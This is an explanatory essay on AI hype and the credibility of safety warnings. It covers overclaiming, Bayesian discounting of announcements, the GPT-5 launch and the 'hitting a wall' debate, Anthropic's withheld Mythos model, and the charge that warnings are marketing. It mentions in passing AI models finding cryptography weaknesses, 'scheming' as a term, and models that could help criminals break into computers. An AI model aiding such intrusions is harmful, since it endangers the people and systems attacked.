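# AI hype and whether real warnings are still believed

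## What hype, warnings and false alarms mean in the AI debate

AI hype means claims about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence offered for them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems often announce breakthroughs, and several also warn that their own systems could be dangerous. Most people outside those companies cannot check the announcements or the warnings, so they have to decide how much to believe. Commentators disagree about how hype affects that decision, since it may lead people to dismiss real advances or panic them into reacting to advances that never happened.

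### The terms

Writers use the word "hype" loosely. Researchers preparing *Beyond the AI Hype*, a Centre for Future Generations report for European policymakers, asked colleagues and experts what "AI hype" meant. Some meant start-ups with valuations far above their profits. Others meant organisations that put the AI label on work that has little to do with AI, or forecasts of how soon AI will be able to do something. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) sets a stricter test, under which a claim about what an AI system can do is hype unless experiments or rigorous theory support it. The experiments must be reproducible, the result must hold outside the original setting, and the wording must be exact, so that a high score on a multiple-choice test is not described as "language understanding".

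Hype in this sense can be hopeful or fearful, and it can also come true. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving as almost a solved problem, and in 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it was achievable "right now". Neither had a car that could drive itself reliably. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some American cities, but both claims went beyond the evidence at the time. Claims can also gain support after being labelled hype. Thais listed the claim that language models can reason as unsupported, but AI systems have since proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove.

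Overclaiming is the narrower fault of announcing a capability that a system does not have or a result that it did not produce. Thais gives the example of Baidu, a Chinese technology company that cheated on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, to get a better figure for its marketing. Overclaims look like capability jumps, which are advances clearly larger than the recent trend would predict.

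A warning signal is evidence or testimony, relevant to what people should do, that a dangerous capability exists or is near. Examples can include a test result or an engineer's resignation letter. A warning is a false alarm if the danger never appears. A miss is a danger that arrives when nobody warned of it or when others ignored the warning. These labels can be hard to apply because people who heed a warning may prevent the danger, which makes the warning look like a false alarm (the "preparedness paradox").

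Discounting means giving a claim less weight because of who makes it or how earlier claims turned out. It is often reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks one new model in ten contains a real jump. Company A announces a breakthrough for 90% of the models that contain one and for 9% of those that do not. After an announcement from company A, the observer should put the chance of a real jump at about 53%. Company B also announces 90% of its real jumps, but it makes the same announcement for 60% of its ordinary models, so its announcements should raise the observer's estimate only from 10% to about 14%. Company B may be telling the truth this time, but its announcement is very weak evidence because it so often says the same about ordinary models.

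### Two opposite errors

An observer who hears of a jump can change course or stay put, and the jump can be real or not.

| | Observers change course | Observers stay put |
|---|---|---|
| The jump is real | Timely response | Error: they ignore a real jump |
| The jump is not real | Error: they react to an unreal jump | Sound discounting |

Hype can make people overreact or underreact, and one announcement can do both to different people. People who believe an inflated announcement may spend money, pass laws or change careers over a capability that does not exist. After believing too many such announcements, they may discount the next one so heavily that they fail to respond to a real jump in capability.

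Being more sceptical or more trusting makes one error less likely but the other more likely, so the sensible balance depends on how harmful each error is. If *C* is the loss from moving for nothing, *M* is the loss from ignoring a real jump, and *p* is the probability that the jump is real, then staying put has an expected loss of *p* × *M* and moving has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Moving is therefore the better bet whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the observer should wait until the jump is more likely than not. If ignoring a real jump would be nine times as harmful, any probability above 10% is enough. So two people can hear company B's announcement, agree on the 14%, and reasonably do different things. Real choices are less stark, because jumps vary in size and people can take small precautions before large ones.

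### Why promotion and warning are hard to tell apart

In September 2026, as technology leaders warned that their own advanced systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what those leaders had to gain. The question comes up readily because the same company typically sells a model, measures its abilities and warns the public about it. The measurements mostly reach the public in "system cards", which describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. These resemble the side-effect notices that come with medicines, but companies publish them voluntarily and choose what goes in, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI told a frightening story that has often been repeated, but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved.

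Private investment in AI came to about $93.5 billion in 2022, eighteen times the 2013 figure, and Thais argues that investors who expect quick returns push developers to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work. Outsiders then have to check the claims, often without access to the systems. But Thais adds that the same pressure leads developers to play down problems of safety and reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every warning is an advertisement. It probably matters which danger a company admits to, because admitting that a model makes mistakes hurts sales, while calling it dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful.

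On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that the "large increase in capabilities" of Claude Mythos Preview had led it to decide against a general release, in a sentence quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A reader can reasonably take that as a safety decision or as praise for the product. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the Mythos class, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. That release is consistent with Anthropic having made the model safer in the interval, but also with it having overstated the danger in April.

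Secrecy can make matters worse even when there is a good reason for it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish their methods. Publishing them could help attackers, but withholding them means that most outsiders have to rely on the two companies and on the US government, to which the companies had reported the weaknesses.

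*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coins the word "glosslighting" for using a term that evokes a rich everyday meaning while keeping a narrow technical one to fall back on. In ordinary speech, an "agent" has intentions and can be blamed, but in engineering the word can mean a program that generates text, calls other software and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The habit goes back to the start of the field. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to win funding for a summer workshop, and within a few years the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a computer to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

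LaCroix and colleagues do not think that speakers need to intend any deception, and they list "scheming", a word from the warnings, alongside words from the advertisements. Their argument shows that listeners may hear more in these words than the technical definition supports, but not that the systems can do little, since a program that only calls other software in a loop may still do a great deal of damage.

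### The hype cycle and the AI winters

A popular model of how expectations for a technology rise and fall is a five-stage curve drawn in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner. A "technology trigger" sets off publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". When early projects fail, expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". The technologies that survive then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary firms use them. Fenn combined two curves, a bell-shaped wave of enthusiasm and a slower, S-shaped improvement in the technology itself. This combination is useful for thinking about AI because it allows for disappointment while capability is still rising.

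The curve is a consultancy's scheme, though, not a tested law. Gartner's analysts argue over where each technology belongs, and one has described the final placement as a judgment call. Journalists at *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the evidence mixed. Its early simulations, in which expectations, media attention and technical progress reinforce one another, do produce an overshoot, but they show only how the curve could arise, not how often it does. Saying that AI is "at the peak" is therefore of little use in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

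AI has been through one or two collapses of expectations, depending on the historian. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account of the first "AI winter", in which exaggerated forecasts were followed by damning official reviews, in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973, and governments cut their funding. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, because the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The winter of the late 1980s is not in doubt. It followed heavy spending on "expert systems", programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules. In 1984 Drew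 McDermott of Yale warned colleagues that excessive expectations would end in disaster. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, describes how the Pentagon's research agency abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and companies gave up on expert systems that needed new experts to maintain them. Research on neural networks, from which today's systems descend, continued under other names, and anyone who had stopped paying attention would have missed it. The winters are good evidence that a field can lose its funding when promises are broken, but weaker evidence about how people respond to warnings, because it was promises that sponsors had grown tired of.

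### Who has to judge, and what they decide

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the cryptography announcement of December 2026 came at the end of a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets. Like most AI announcements, it reached people with different decisions to make.

- Officials decide whether to issue orders, write laws or spend public money. In this case the US government called for a faster move to "post-quantum" cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics.
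- Security staff decide what to repair or replace, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Staff elsewhere have to choose whether to follow without seeing the methods.
- Members of the public decide whether to believe AI companies at all, and may then vote, invest or choose a career accordingly.
- Mathematicians decide whether a claimed proof deserves weeks of expert checking, and whether to go on working on a problem that a machine may have solved.
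- AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, decide which future to prepare for. If very capable systems are two years away, slow basic research may finish too late to help. If they are fifteen years away, dropping that research would be a waste.

The two errors harm these groups to different degrees. An organisation that replaces its encryption early has mostly done sooner what it would have had to do anyway, while one that wrongly waits may expose its secrets. A mathematician who ignores a correct proof for a month loses little, but a safety researcher who abandons five years of work over an announcement may not get those years back. Advice to take warnings more seriously, or less seriously, is therefore hard to assess without knowing who it is for.

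There are four competing views of how hype affects these decisions. One is that companies that overclaim lose people's trust, so people ignore their warnings when a real jump in capability comes. Critics of the companies hold that the warnings are themselves marketing and should be ignored. Others worry that strategists will take the announcements at face value and change course too early, on evidence too weak to justify it. Still others think there are too few warnings, because people with real evidence of danger keep quiet for fear of raising a false alarm.

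## The view that overclaiming uses up the credibility of real warnings

People who have heard many empty announcements may not believe a true one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks and wanted the warnings about AI to succeed, raised this worry with colleagues in a 2023 forum post, "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage". Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had just signed public statements about the risk of human extinction, and political leaders had promised to examine it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this success might have come too early.

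He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty, but his conversations with people outside the field suggested that they were hearing far more urgent warnings. He argued that if 2028 arrived without a catastrophe, the alarm of 2023 would look silly, and the politicians who had backed it would regret doing so. Anyone who tried to raise support again, when the danger was actually getting close, would face an audience that remembered the earlier alarm.

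He did not call the campaign a mistake. He asked colleagues to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous systems would arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that the work had to start anyway because there was so much to do. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who study AI's current harms, because in five years those researchers might look like the ones who had been right.

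One reader replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think the warnings foolish, and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that this was a strong counter-argument. Another thought that impressive systems would make the warnings less credible, because people who benefited from them would take the lack of disaster so far as proof that the worriers had been wrong. Both could be right, since the public can become more convinced that AI is powerful while becoming less convinced that it is dangerous.

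The worry is most serious for dangers that nobody can see yet. A villager can check a flood warning by looking at the river. When the danger is years away, most listeners have little to judge a warning by except the track record of the people giving it, so a bad record is hard to make up for.

### How listeners learn to discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how a record of overclaiming does its damage. Take the same invented figures as before, with a real jump in one new model in ten and a company that announces 90% of its real jumps. Let *f* be the share of ordinary models for which it announces a jump anyway. After an announcement, the probability that the jump is real is

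(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*)

If *f* is 0.1, this comes to 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. If *f* is 0.5, it comes to 0.09 / 0.54, or about 17%.

Listeners have to learn *f* over time. They start with a vague guess, which is often represented by a Beta distribution and works like a tally of remembered cases. Beta(1, 4) is like remembering one ordinary model that the company hyped and four that it did not, so the average guess for *f* is 0.2. A listener with that guess gives the company's first announcement a 33% chance of being true. If the company then releases three ordinary models and announces a breakthrough each time, the tally becomes Beta(4, 4), the average guess rises to 0.5, and the listener gives the next announcement a 17% chance of being true.

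| What the listener has to go on | Average guess for *f* | Belief that the announced jump is real |
|---|---|---|
| The first guess only | 0.2 | 33% |
| Three ordinary models, none of them hyped | 0.125 | 44% |
| Three ordinary models, all of them hyped | 0.5 | 17% |
| Three hyped models, then a new one that passes an outside test | 0.5 | 78% |

Trust takes longer to regain than to lose. To bring the average guess back to 0.2, the company would have to release twelve ordinary models in a row without hyping any of them. How much trust is lost depends on how many cases the listener already remembered. Someone who starts with fifty remembered cases in the same proportion drops only from 33% to 29% after the same three empty announcements. Newcomers with short track records should therefore lose credibility fastest, and in 2023 most people had only just started listening to AI companies.

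The last row of the table adds evidence from outside the company. Suppose independent examiners have a test that 90% of real jumps and only 5% of ordinary models pass. A model is then 18 times as likely to pass if the jump is real, and a pass raises belief in the jump from 17% to 78%, despite the company's poor record. This calculation assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the company. If the company chose the test, or trained the model for it, a pass is weaker evidence.

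A company that announces a jump with every release also gives its listeners no information, so they stay at the 10% they started with. A company's announcements can't lower that estimate unless it hypes ordinary models more often than real jumps. So a bad record can lead people to ignore an announcement, but they would need evidence about the technology itself to have a reason to think that progress has stopped.

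### How one speaker's overclaim costs another

Many people judge "AI people" as a group. If some of the group's claims turn out to be empty, credibility spillover occurs, meaning that these listeners trust everyone in the group less, including those who did not overclaim.

A listener who applies the first guess above to a safety researcher who has never announced anything gives her warning a 33% chance of being right. If he counts each of the company's three empty announcements as half a mark against her, he gives it 21%, and if he counts them in full, 17%. The company's announcements can therefore reduce her credibility by up to half, although she made none of them.

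Discounting a safety researcher's warning because an AI company has exaggerated may be unfair to her, but it can be rational. If safety researchers judge how fast AI is moving from company announcements, exaggerated announcements will lead to exaggerated warnings, and a listener is right to discount both. It is a mistake to discount her warning if she has separate evidence, or if she had said all along that the company was exaggerating.

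Spillover strengthens the case against overclaiming because a company that exaggerates keeps the publicity but shares the loss of public trust with everyone who may later need it. Each company then has a reason to exaggerate more than would be good for the field. Spillover also limits what Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice could achieve, because careful wording by safety researchers does not restrain a company with a product to launch.

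### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5

In the weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about the model on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* reported that testing it had frightened him and that he had compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He also described a much milder incident. According to Storyboard18, he gave GPT-5 a hard question from an email and felt "useless relative to the AI" when it answered at once. The TechRadar writer already thought Altman's tone would arouse more scepticism than alarm, so some discounting of his warnings had begun before anyone outside OpenAI could judge the model.

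The day before GPT-5 launched, Altman told journalists that using it was like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, 2025). He also called it a "significant step" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's announcement promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" (quoted in Sutherland, *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5*). *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (OpenAI, 2025), a page for business customers, made the more modest claim that GPT-5 was the company's smartest, fastest and most useful model yet, which could be true even if it were not much better than the last one.

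Many users were unhappy with the GPT-5 launch, though often for reasons that had little to do with the model's intelligence. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning, and people who liked the warmth of GPT-4o found its replacement cold. One compared it to an "overworked secretary" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). More than 4,000 people signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within days. At a dinner with reporters, Altman admitted to having "totally screwed up" parts of the launch. He added that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. That may have been true, but the reporters could not check it, and the claim was unlikely to persuade people so soon after a troubled launch.

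Evans (2025), a technology analyst, thought that GPT-5 continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years. He blamed the backlash on the model's name, since few people would have expected a revolution from "GPT-4.6", and on OpenAI's leaders, who had casually used words like "super-intelligence".

Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert in any topic" was hype, since no evidence at the launch covered every topic. Whether OpenAI's promise of a "significant leap" was an overclaim depends on the comparison, because GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 but only somewhat ahead of o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024. A clearer overclaim came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and then had to withdraw the claim.

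### The reports that AI had hit a wall

Within two weeks, disappointment with GPT-5 had led commentators to question the progress of the whole field. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". In The Conversation (2025), an academic suggested that the release might mark the beginning of the end for ever more complicated models that nobody can understand.

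Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the New Yorker, gave the most careful version of the theory. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he explained that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their abilities to "pretraining", in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Companies improved each model mainly by making it bigger and giving it more text. After GPT-4 this brought smaller returns, and the companies turned to "post-training", which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to yield better products but not the large leaps that the companies' leaders were predicting, and he advised readers to turn their attention away from those leaders' claims.

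Newport's New Yorker article contains two separate arguments. The first, his account of pretraining, is evidence about the technology. If it was correct, it was a reason to expect fewer jumps, no matter who announced them. The second, his advice to stop listening, is about the people making predictions. Newport joined the two in a passage that onfocus (2025) reproduced, writing that "bombastic predictions" had become harder to take at face value and that critics such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long called the technology overrated, seemed increasingly moderate. A reader could accept the second argument and still expect rapid progress, but that month's coverage usually presented both.

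The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the first argument in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He thought people were making the wrong comparison, because they had measured GPT-4 against much older technology but GPT-5 against rival models only a few months old. GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were large. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. Some of the tests that seemed to show a slowdown left little room for higher scores. On one general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, so no later model could gain another 42 points.

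Lovely's best evidence came from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR measures programming tasks by how long they would take a human, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 50% reliability. GPT-3 managed tasks of nine seconds, GPT-4 five minutes, and GPT-5 two hours and seventeen minutes. That is a 33-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 27-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Lovely read as a sign of a relative slowdown. He may have conceded too much, because the second increase took only 29 months, compared with 34 for the first. Task length doubled about every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it.

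Comparisons with GPT-4 cannot show whether progress had slowed in the last few months, which was what many of the articles were about. But Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* noted that GPT-5 also fell right on METR's recent trend. It is less clear how much that trend tells us about useful work. METR had just found that AI agents often wrote code that functioned correctly but needed more work before anyone could use it. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies calling the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. So there was a reasonable case that the measured progress overstated the practical progress, but hardly any case that progress had stopped. The more confident reports of a wall went beyond their evidence, which by the usual test makes them hype as well.

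Some of the reporting was also careless. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications rather than abstract ideas like AGI. According to Obsolete, the newspaper left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly and far more was coming. The newspaper changed the article after he complained.

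Lovely blamed Altman too, for a reason that bears directly on warnings. OpenAI had long defended "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing improvements gradually so that society can adjust, but this makes each improvement look minor. Lovely thought that OpenAI could have given the GPT-5 name to o3, which had beaten the previous best results on some of the hardest tests by more than ten percentage points. Instead, the company attached the name and its grand promises to a smaller improvement, and the public judged the whole series of improvements by that one.

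### Why David Sacks thought the doomers were wrong

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Transformer suggested that a false sense of security among people like Sacks might be the worst effect of the botched launch. If that is what happened, it is an example of spillover, in which the White House stopped listening to safety researchers because of a company's sales talk.

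Sacks gave other reasons. His full text, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, does not mention GPT-5 or call any model a disappointment. Sacks praised the strong improvement across the leading companies. He disputed the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which one model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the best models were scoring about the same, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising in different things. Cowen agreed with him while being "quite pleased with GPT-5", so people evidently did not have to feel let down to reach Sacks's conclusion.

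In the rest of the post, Sacks welcomed the rivalry between five American companies and the spread of open-source models, which he thought offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He also argued that models still needed people to set their goals, prompt them and check their output, so predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted this claim with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs that July, with nearly half of them linked to AI and other new technology.

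The post is sound about August 2025, when no company had pulled far ahead. It is much weaker as a refutation of the doomers, because companies overtaking one another shows only that a take-off had not begun. *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off scenario of that year, did not expect the decisive stage until 2027. Some dangers also don't require a single winner, since five evenly matched companies could each build a model that helps criminals break into computers. Sacks himself allowed for some of this, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* prominently quoted his remark that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

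Disappointment with GPT-5, which launched in August 2025, probably did not change Sacks's mind. Earlier that year, while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, he was already denouncing an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" on X. On the podcast he co-hosts, the speakers noted that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising, and said that the fears raised at the first international AI safety summit had been discredited. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October he accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). It is hard to find a difference between what he said before the launch and what he said after it. He discounted the warnings mainly because of who gave them and what he thought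 those people wanted, and the launch probably gave him a good opportunity to say so.

The GPT-5 launch may have had more effect on people with weaker opinions. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington, was struck by how quickly policy circles there had started asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", though he did not think it was one. Hiltzik (2025), in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* in the Los Angeles Times, wrote that the perception of AI as a coming threat to humanity "came to a screeching halt" on the day of the launch. This is spillover from disappointment with a product to doubt about the danger, although the doubt is partly reasonable, because a model that is weaker than expected is some evidence that dangerous models are further off.

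There is little evidence that the launch changed policy. Lovely noted that Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon after Sacks's post. But Nvidia had said in mid-July, three weeks before the launch, that the government had promised it the export licences, so GPT-5 cannot explain that decision.

### Whether the safety advocates had cried wolf

If AI safety advocates have lost credibility through false alarms, it should be possible to identify those alarms. The forum essay "Are AI safetyists crying wolf?", written in early 2025 by an author who shares the advocates' fears, looks for them. A remark by New York Times columnist Kevin Roose prompted the essay. He said people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

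The author asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. The documents that critics cite most often contained none either. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading researchers signed that year. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, did give a date range, but he was forecasting smarter-than-human systems within five to twenty years of 2023, which can't be proved false until 2043. Critics remember OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as an early false alarm, but the company said it feared misinformation and other misuse, not catastrophe.

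The search did find some embarrassing cases. The Future Society, a respectable non-profit, had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but models already in public use exceeded that threshold. StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly said that models of about that size risked human extinction and demanded their deletion. The author considered StopAI a real but fringe case of crying wolf, and argued that calling for precautions is not predicting disaster. That is correct, just as buying fire insurance is not predicting a fire, but someone who hears a demand for emergency rules will probably infer that the speaker expects an emergency.

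This was not a hard test. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic to the author's side, and the bar was high, as the author admitted. Vague warnings pass such a test easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic advocates, has repeatedly refused to give dates. He thereby avoids missed predictions about timing, but listeners can't find out whether he is reliable. The author accepted a time limit on the defence, writing that it would be fair to say the advocates had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

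The essay undermines one version of the complaint. Critics who say that safety advocates have a long list of failed predictions ought to produce it, and those whom the author checked had not. The essay does much less to show that the advocates have kept their credibility. Listeners judge them by what they remember hearing, including headlines, demands for a pause and Altman's remarks about the Manhattan Project, so advocates can lose trust over predictions they never made. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already noticed that people outside the field were hearing more urgency than many experts felt.

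### The year after GPT-5

Newport only asked whether progress might level off "for a while", but anyone who planned on AI staying roughly as good as it was in August 2025 was wrong within about eight months. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (Albergotti, 2026) described that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-cyber as a step up in capability.

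Belief in the danger returned quickly as well. At a conference in Washington that week in April, Albergotti found that Mythos had frightened many people from outside the technology industry. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* described the model as having moved AI risk from theory to reality for many people. These are impressions, not measurements of trust, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the hype of 2025 had used up the public's willingness to listen. OpenAI disappointed people in August, while Anthropic alarmed them in April, so either the disappointment did little to reduce trust in other companies' warnings or the new evidence was strong enough to overcome it, as a passed test does in the arithmetic above.

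The view is more defensible as a claim that overclaiming delays belief. People came to believe the warnings once a model could already do the dangerous thing, but belief is most useful before that point. It is unclear how much the GPT-5 episode added to the delay, since nobody has shown that a particular company or ministry put off its preparations because of it. But the Stimson Center also observed that the debate after Mythos had "taken on an edge of panic", which is roughly what one would expect from people who had not been preparing.

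## The view that the warnings are sales talk

Some critics did not welcome the return of public alarm in 2026. They thought people had been right to discount the AI companies' warnings and should have kept doing so, because a company that calls its own product a threat to humanity is also advertising it.

These critics often use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay about critics of technology, titled "You're Doing It Wrong" according to Vice. Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises Vinsel's complaint that even critics often hype the technologies they attack, because this makes the dangers look bigger.

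*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives an example of how a warning can backfire. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma thinks such software cannot work, because people do not show their feelings in any uniform way. A law written to address Merkley's worry might stop the police from using the software at protests but still let employers use it on job applicants. It would also support the manufacturers' claim that their software can read emotions.

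By 2026 writers were applying Vinsel's word "criti-hype" to the companies. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, describes it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. This is a different charge, because the critics Vinsel described believe too much of what they hear, whereas an executive who exaggerates a danger may profit from it. In either sense, the word fits only if the danger is exaggerated, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

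### Who gains from the fear

Seymour's article appeared on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about human extinction. Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College, made a similar case in October in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Seymour accepts that the insiders speak in good faith. Serazio doesn't call them liars either, but he thinks their hand-wringing helps to sell AI whether they intend it or not. Between them, the critics make four claims about what the warnings do, and each needs its own evidence.

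The best-known claim is that warning about AI's dangers advertises its power. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Brian Merchant had already written in the Los Angeles Times, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, that a company need not worry about scaring off customers "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". Techdirt compares this with the alarm over Facebook after 2016, when people who blamed targeted messages on Facebook for Brexit and Donald Trump's election were also unintentionally telling advertisers that Facebook could change minds.

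Serazio's own research fits this claim poorly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including empowerment and efficiency. The commercials encourage viewers to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear sold chatbots to the public, companies would presumably use it in some of their advertising. Extinction talk may still impress investors and governments, who care more about what the technology could become.

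Cal Newport, who had advised readers to ignore the companies' predictions after GPT-5, calls the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The comparison shows how strange the AI companies' conduct is, but it gives less support to the view that the conduct is marketing, since Ford would sell fewer trucks after such a report. Nobody who read the report would conclude that the trucks were safe, either.

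A second claim is that fear attracts investment. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, and investors at that price need a reason to expect something unprecedented. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the same connection. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself, and AI companies were raising record sums at the time. But AI companies are nearly always raising money, so almost any warning they give will come shortly before a funding round. Investors also don't seem to need fear to persuade them. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was comparing AI to a microwave oven.

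Critics also suspect that fear favours established companies when governments write rules. Safety laws impose costs that a large company can afford and a small rival may not, and David Sacks based his 2025 complaint against Anthropic on this argument. Jones suspects the same, and cites Anthropic's efforts to get American states to regulate AI faster. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set binding safety rules for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that had been spreading fear to get regulation should have welcomed the bill. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) makes a different accusation, that talk of apocalypse misdirects both regulation and opposition. Either accusation could be true of a particular company, but proving it would take a record of which laws the company supported and which rivals those laws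 hurt.

The last claim is that extinction talk hides present harms, such as bias, copyright theft and environmental damage. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's abilities has made things worse by encouraging people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready and to accept its answers when they are wrong. Extinction talk could hide present harms even if every warning were sincere and nobody profited. The claim is a good reason to spend more effort on those harms, but it doesn't justify disbelieving a warning, since a true warning can also distract people.

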